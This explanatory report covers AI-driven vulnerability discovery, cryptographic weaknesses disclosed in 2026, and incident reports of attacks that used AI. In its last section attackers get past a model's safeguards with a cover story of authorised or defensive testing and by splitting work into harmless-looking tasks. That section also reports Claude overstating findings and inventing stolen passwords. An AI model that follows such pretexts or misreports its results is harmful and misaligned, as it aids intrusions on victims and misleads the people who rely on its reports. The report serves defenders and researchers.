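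Discoveries are harder to score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program still contains, so counting discoveries doesn't give a success rate. A discovery may also not be new, since another researcher may have already reported the flaw privately. Someone also has to check each discovery, and much of that work falls to the software's maintainers.

### From one flaw to 500

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent developed from Glazunov and Brand's system, had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release.

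In January 2026 the security company AISLE reported 12 new flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library that once contained the Heartbleed flaw. Even the flyingpenguin blog post *Cartel or Not?*, which is scathing about Anthropic's later announcements, treats AISLE's work as properly documented. A month later Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. Some had gone undetected for decades, according to Fortune (2026). The count was Anthropic's own, and TechInformed noted that the company was still checking the flaws and reporting them to maintainers.

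### How the Mythos Preview search worked

Carlini and colleagues published their study of Mythos Preview in April 2026. They used their simple scaffold, in which copies of the agent search different files of an isolated program in parallel. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 to set the search order. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet would get a 5.

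After a sanitizer confirmed a memory error, another copy of the model filtered out flaws that were genuine but would affect perhaps one user in a million. Human contractors checked the most severe of the remaining reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm, so the results provide less evidence about other kinds of flaw.

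The team compared models by running them on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program accepts outside data. They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the highest, all in fully patched software.

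With the same number of attempts, the newer model caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, but the largest difference was at the top of the scale. This fits Epoch AI's view that the model's major advance was in exploitation.

### The $50 discovery

The study's best-known find was in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and is often used to run firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Mythos Preview found that two small mistakes in that code, each normally harmless, together allowed a stranger to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts network connections. Reviewers had missed the flaw for 27 years, and OpenBSD's developers have since patched it.

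The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. If one run in 1,000 finds a particular flaw, someone who wants that flaw should expect to pay for about 1,000 runs.

The $20,000 also covered runs that produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was about $400 if there were 50 in total. A search of the FFmpeg video library took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, including the one dating from 2003. Automated testing tools had run the line containing that flaw five million times without detecting it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). These figures exclude the human work of checking and repairing the flaws, which soon became the larger problem.

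### Were there really thousands of serious flaws?

At launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but the evidence published that day was much more limited. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the model's 244-page technical report gave no count of new flaws.

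The 198 reports were a weak basis for a claim about thousands, because Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings rather than a random selection. Six weeks later, the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided a larger sample. By then the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They found that 90.6% were real but that only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If that 62.4% rate held for the rest, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. "Thousands" was a reasonable projection, but by the May update reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical.

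Maintainers may judge findings more harshly than security firms do. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, only a sixth of everything the models had flagged, and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) real, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The 6,009 include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported to them.

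Some news coverage reported far fewer fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites 217, a figure from the security company VulnCheck. According to KIberblick, the figures differ because VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. Neither figure shows how many of the unpatched findings are wrong, because some are still waiting for a maintainer's attention and maintainers may decide that others are not worth fixing.

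### What happened to the sealed reports

Describing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of 15 documents about them. A hash is a short code computed from a document's text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July the post still listed all 15 hashes without links, which was within the deadline for any flaw reported after early March.

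One of the 15 covers a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. AWS (2026) has since patched a flaw of this general kind in its Firecracker software and thanked Anthropic for reporting it, though it may not be the same flaw.

In May Anthropic also started a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November. Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, the ledger links to the full report, which readers can check against the hash. It uses a longer kind of hash than the April post, so readers cannot simply look up the original 15 there. Anthropic had also marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

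A hash is good evidence that Anthropic had a document when it published the hash. The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A hash also can't show that a flaw is real, because the sealed file could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admit.

### What maintainers say

Mozilla's experience was the most favourable. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that the repairs took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

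The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. At first, many of the AI reports it received were fabricated. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that cited a nonexistent function and a debugging session that never took place. In February 2026, the volume of such reports led curl to stop paying rewards for flaws. Later in the year the reports became accurate but kept coming in large numbers. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called them typically correct, though far too wordy. Flaws found by AI leave users just as exposed as any others, and he rejected the suggestion that the project should ignore the reports.

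In May, Mythos Preview's first results on curl listed five "confirmed" flaws. After hours of checking, curl's developers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote about this, which drew other researchers to curl. According to AISLE (2026), a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most of any release in the project's history.

In late August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and submitted 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE sells this system, so it had an incentive to publicise the comparison. But the episode shows that one tool's failure to find flaws is poor evidence that a program has none left.

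By October curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, announced that the project would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only the more serious ones private.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's OSS Scanner service skips the human review and sends reports directly to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

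The developers of curl signed up, and on 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the scanner had rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. The scanner also listed 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck reports that, of the first 34 claimed vulnerabilities, the developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. They therefore accepted about a quarter of the 25 they had assessed.

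The same service did much better on radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its maintainer, who uses the name pancake, received 372 reports and found no false positives among them. Pancake had already fixed everything that an OpenAI programme had found earlier in the year.

The results probably differ partly because the maintainers were judging different things. The radare2 reports included crash records and instructions for reproducing each flaw, so pancake could confirm that the errors were real. Stenberg's team also had to decide whether each error let anyone do something they shouldn't. Stenberg considers AI excellent at finding bugs but still weak at understanding what makes one a security problem. People and machines had also searched curl unusually thoroughly, so fewer serious flaws were left to find.

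There is less public evidence for the Linux kernel. Anthropic cites a message on one of the kernel's mailing lists as an example of maintainers now receiving high-quality reports, but an example chosen by the company is weak evidence of what the typical report is like. Anthropic's dashboard does list published CVE entries for two kernel flaws found by its models, both rated high severity.

Even accurate reports take time to handle. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days, and finds that better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. One person working on radare2 as a hobby faced 372 repairs under a policy of fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

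### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Soon after the April announcement, AISLE challenged the idea that these discoveries required a model like Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use.

Critics objected that AISLE had shown the models where to look by giving them the code that Anthropic had already identified as faulty. This is a serious problem, because searching for a flaw is much harder than recognising one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a small model always recognises the faulty one but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones. The model would score 100% if tested on the faulty function alone, but a search of the whole program would return the one real flaw among about 200 false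 alarms.

The objection is not conclusive, though, because a scaffold can filter out some false alarms. If the small model can also write an input to trigger each suspected memory error, a sanitizer can reject the false alarms automatically. A fair test would give small and large models the same scaffold and budget, and a whole program in which nobody knows where the flaws are.

AISLE's discoveries in curl meet the last of these conditions. They include the oldest security flaw ever reported in the project, and nobody could have told the system where to find it. But they are evidence about AISLE's complete system, not about small models on their own. Different tools also find some of the same flaws. In an earlier post, VulnCheck noticed that some fixes predated Anthropic's reports, and that AISLE had found and repaired one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

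Carlini and colleagues' OSS-Fuzz comparison gave each model the same number of attempts, but it tested only Anthropic's models, none of them small. The researchers also said Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Overall, the evidence suggests that withholding the strongest model does little to stop other people from finding flaws, though it may do more to limit their ability to exploit them.

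### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programme

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The project began on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

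After the first month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 flaws. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without publishing what they found, so those flaws never appear on Anthropic's dashboard. The partners also asked for confidentiality agreements at the start, though Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later loosened them so partners could share more.

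Companies have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. Users of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, using the publicly available model Opus 4.7. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The customers had paid staff repairing their own code, while many maintainers were volunteers who also had to coordinate each disclosure.

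Anthropic has since widened access. In August it added the successor model, Mythos 5, to Claude Security and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

OpenAI launched Aardvark, a tool that looks for flaws in code, in late 2025. It then restricted its specialised model GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same way that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was to go to selected defenders. Approved users now get access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

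OpenAI's tools had mixed results on radare2 and curl, according to accounts from the two projects. The tools found real flaws in radare2 but missed many that Anthropic's scanner later reported. In August they found no further flaws in curl, but AISLE found some shortly afterwards. Two projects are too few for a comparison between the companies.

### A month of scanning government code

In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine UK public bodies used leading AI models to scan openly published government code that was already in use. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including one that would have let an outsider, by posting a comment, run code on a system that helps build an important public service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of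 the 407.

The £32 figure does not include the salaries of everyone involved. The 407 include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways. The government has not said how many were both new and serious.

Each team built its own scaffold. One team passed every finding through six agents, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line. Another ran conventional scanners first and then had the models investigate the results. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which conventional scanners cannot do.

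The government concluded that the model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the setup is good. This supports part of AISLE's argument, but the finding does not extend to small models. Like the maintainers, the teams found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Poorly planned scans passed the work on to security staff who were already overstretched.

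## Flaws in hardware and cryptography

Developers can fix most software flaws by changing code and sending out an update. Flaws in chips and in the mathematics behind encryption are often harder to fix, because the only fix may be to replace the chip or the encryption method on every system that uses it.

### Why chips are a different problem

Engineers describe a processor in a specialised programming language before a factory makes it. At that stage they can read the design for mistakes, simulate the chip and correct errors much as they would in software. Once the chip has shipped, nobody can change its circuits, but the maker can sometimes change its behaviour with new microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor, or ask operating-system developers to work around the faulty feature. Spectre, a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, came from a technique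 that most fast processors use to run instructions ahead of time. Microcode and software changes reduced the danger and sometimes slowed the processors, but the underlying design remained in chips already in use.

Firmware, the software built into a device, is easier to change than a circuit, though an old router may never get the update.

Flaws in chips are also harder to confirm automatically. Testers commonly run the same short program on the simulated processor and on a reference model, a simpler simulator of how the processor should behave. If the results differ, an engineer has to find out whether the design is wrong, the reference model is wrong, or the official specification allows both results. Some security flaws cause no difference in the results. For example, a processor can give every correct answer and still reveal a password through tiny variations in how long it takes.

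A language model could help by reading the design for mistakes or by writing the test programs. Good results at reading designs mean little unless the study also reports the number of false alarms on sound designs. Test programs are usually judged by coverage, the share of the design that they exercise. A fair comparison with older test generators gives them the same simulation time as the model's programs. As with fuzzing, even full coverage doesn't rule out flaws. The AI results on ordinary software don't measure either skill, because those agents could usually confirm a flaw by running the real program.

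### A faulty program or faulty mathematics

Suppose the library from the earlier examples encrypts its members' passwords when they are sent over the internet. A published standard defines the algorithm, the mathematical procedure for scrambling the data. Programmers then implement the algorithm in a cryptographic library, which is code that other software can reuse.

A mistake in the code that implements a cryptographic algorithm can expose passwords even if the algorithm is perfect. Examples include Heartbleed and the flaws in cryptographic libraries that Anthropic reported in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. Such a flaw affects the users of one program, or of several programs that share the faulty code, and a patch fixes it.

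A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm gives an attacker a shortcut through a calculation that should take too long to be practical. It affects every program that uses the algorithm, even those with no programming errors. Users have to switch to a different algorithm, or at least to a stronger version of the same one.

However, a weakness in an algorithm does not always make an attack practical, so a "weakened" algorithm may not be "broken". Suppose the best known attack takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps and someone finds one that takes 2<sup>100</sup>. Cryptographers would take the new attack very seriously because it is about 270 million times faster, but it would still be far too slow to use.

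### Two attacks found in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two mathematical attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate in NIST's programme to choose new standards. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model completed the research in about 60 hours.

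The second attack targets AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared secret key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up an existing attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, which normally has ten rounds. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The HAWK attack is easier for other people to check than the AES result, which is a theoretical speed-up. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. For a theoretical speed-up, a computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem was stated correctly.

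HAWK also shows the benefit of finding a weakness early. NIST can reject or change a candidate algorithm before anyone depends on it, just as an engineer can correct a chip design before manufacture. The discoveries announced in December, however, concern algorithms that people already use.

### What the companies and governments disclosed

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread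 threat".

Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so a second government has judged it valid but did not make it independently.

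On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they were the source. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government, and they too saw no immediate threat to the public.

They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses, or how much computing an attack would need. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge how close the weaknesses come to allowing a usable attack.

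The official confirmations are good evidence that the weaknesses are real. Before the companies' announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That view is compatible with the announcement, because the companies disclosed weaknesses but did not claim that anyone could now read encrypted traffic at will.

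### What is known about RSA-2048

RSA is a long-established method for encryption and digital signatures, and RSA-2048 uses keys 2,048 bits long. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The report is reassuring, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm it in their statement, which does not mention RSA.

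Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that were never approved for national security systems. The NSA does not say that any of these methods has been broken, so its guidance does not identify the affected algorithms. It also suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, could serve as a stopgap on systems that cannot yet change.

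### Secrecy and its costs

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the maker releases a patch, but the remedy here is a migration that many organisations expected to take years.

Secrecy may not protect them for that long. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so a third discovery is more plausible, and other researchers now know there is something to find. As with any zero-day, someone may also have found the weaknesses earlier and kept quiet.

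Withholding the algorithms' names also prevents people from telling whether their systems are affected. Bitcoin fell about 15% at one point on 3 December, and bloomingbit links the fall to worries about the undisclosed algorithms. There was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to take control of a Bitcoin wallet.

### Why the newer standards matter

Researchers developed NIST's post-quantum standards because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the older cryptography. The new standards rely on different mathematics. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the standards also do not share the newly found weaknesses, so migrating to them deals with both problems.

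Migration is urgent even without an immediate threat, because encrypted data can be stolen now and read later. In a passage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting such data. If someone records the library's traffic in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2030, a migration in 2028 will not protect the records sent before it. An attacker who learns to forge signatures could also pass off malicious software as a genuine update, but only on systems that still accept the old signature method.

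The companies that know most about the findings are moving faster than the official timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, starting with critical systems. Cloudflare, whose chief executive said it had been briefed, moved its target from 2029 to 2027. A US executive order from June requires the most important government systems to change their key-exchange methods by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. Large technology companies can update their systems more easily than hospitals or power stations, so the difference in dates is not by itself a measure of how serious the weaknesses are.

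### Anthropic's separate results on lattices

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a different set of results, which caused some confusion. These results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on certain lattice problems being very hard to solve. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may also give attackers more to exploit.

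Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. The running time of an exponential attack grows much faster. As a simplified comparison, when *n* is 1,024, 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 2<sup>1,024</sup>, while *n* raised to the power log<sub>2</sub> *n* is 2<sup>100</sup>.

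That comparison does not show how much computation an attack on the real standards would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. The number of components also appears in the exponent of the attack's running time. For the smallest versions of the standards, the group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

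NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's research and remains confident in its standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it isn't clear whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. The group still recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

Outside cryptographers could make these estimates because Anthropic shared the lattice results with some of them on 16 November and published them two weeks later. They cannot do the same for the December discoveries while the details remain secret.

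### One standard, many organisations

Paoletto points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that banks, messaging services, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids all depend on cryptography. Two organisations with no supplier or software in common may still use the same algorithm, because their systems have to communicate with everyone else's. If the algorithm has a weakness, buying from different suppliers does not protect them.

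Organizations also cannot always replace their encryption alone. A website that changes its encryption still has to communicate with visitors whose devices support only the old method, or turn them away. Some devices have the old algorithm built into their circuits, and the NSA warns that late changes could require costly hardware replacement. Whitehouse said, however, that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates would get the improvement without any action by their owners. The remaining 30% may include traffic from many of the systems that are hardest to change.

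A shared weakness would cause an organisation a loss only if an attacker had the method, enough computing power, and access to the encrypted data or to a system that accepts forged signatures. A government might reserve an expensive attack for a few valuable targets. If attacks became cheap, many organisations could suffer losses from the same cause, which insurers call accumulation.

Migration also creates a new shared dependency, since much of the world is moving to standards based on structured lattices. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to defeat both methods to read the data. The group also recommends building systems that allow an algorithm to be replaced quickly, and asks NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are less efficient. These measures cost money and use more computing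 time, but they would make the next mathematical discovery less likely to expose everyone at once.

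## Reported attacks that used AI

Tests and newly found flaws show what AI systems can do, but outsiders depend on incident reports to learn how criminals and spies have used these systems. Investigators write these reports by reconstructing an attack afterwards from partial records.

### Who sees what

Suppose an intruder uses an agent to steal a library's member records. The library's logs record a login at 2 a.m. and the copying of a large amount of data from the database, but not whether a person or a program entered the commands. The company that runs the model has the intruder's requests and the model's replies, but no other view of the library's network. If the intruder ran an open-weight model privately, no AI company has a record. A security firm that investigates later may find the intruder's tools, but has to infer who or what wrote them.

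Each of these parties also has an interest in how an attack is described. An AI company can use a report to advertise its vigilance and its model's power, a security firm sells protection, and a victim looks less careless if the attacker was exceptional. Their reports may still be accurate, but it matters how much of them outsiders can check. Investigators often help by publishing indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs.

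### One extortionist and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to release it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

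A criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of internet-facing systems for weak points, help during live break-ins, sort the stolen files and write ransom notes. The stolen data included medical and financial records. Claude Code also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid.

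Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account because the company named no victims, gave technical indicators only to selected partners, and published simulated ransom notes instead of the originals.

Anthropic's description of the human role also changed. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic contrasted the case with a newer one and said people had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can work on every stage of an attack while a person decides what happens next.

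### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The newer case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused targets with breaches. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

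The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

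Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the model spent 1 to 6 hours on a task and the operator spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing it. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The percentage can understate how much the attack depended on people. Someone who picks the target and approves the break-in takes only two of thousands of actions, but the attack would not happen without those two. The figure also covers only tactical work, so it excludes building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, so AI saved a lot of labour even though the attack was not fully automated.

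### False successes and missing evidence

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up. It reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Testing whether a password works is easy to automate, but judging whether a document is secret is harder.

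Critics complained that they could not check Anthropic's results either. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were standard ones that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for coming forward but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with companies and research labs.

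The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and the choice of targets. He also said that the attackers worked office hours, took weekends off and paused on a Chinese holiday, and that there was other evidence he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested that they may have wanted publicity. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is slightly more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

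None of these objections shows that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic's admission that its model invented results also makes the report somewhat more credible, because an advertisement would probably have left that out. But Anthropic made at least one large error in publicising the case. Its summary first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Murray argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people who thought AI was bad at hacking would be foolish to assume it would stay that way, and the results of 2026 have supported that.

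### A zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit in criminals' possession that Google believed was developed with AI. The exploit let an intruder with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular open-source administration tool. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Google reported no victims.

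Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. It based this on the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, was laid out neatly, like a textbook example, and included a severity score that appeared to be invented. The flaw was also a logic error, a type of flaw that fuzzers tend to miss and language models are increasingly good at noticing.

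This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the logic error and then asked a model for the code. Google did not name the criminals or the tool, so outsiders could not easily examine the case. A more careful criminal could also have deleted the explanations and the invented score, leaving Google with much less reason to suspect AI.

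### From patch to attack without a person

In November, Google reported something closer to a fully automatic attack. Its analysts had found a framework, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed server. It connects several agents to both commercial and privately run models. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the framework continuously compares widely used software before and after a patch, works out what the patch repaired, writes an exploit and launches it. Xiao and colleagues had tested the first part of this process in a laboratory.

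The server also held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking operator but does not show that a government was involved, and Google named no group or state. People had built the framework and set it up, but according to Google, nobody had to step in between the patch and the break-in. In its previous quarterly report, two months earlier, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous systems of this kind used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

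The server held both the framework and the stolen data, which is strong evidence that the operator attacked those sites. Whether a person helped with a particular break-in is harder to determine, especially since the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access. Google could study the framework because the operator had left the server open. The agents left conspicuous traces, which for now makes such attacks easier to detect.

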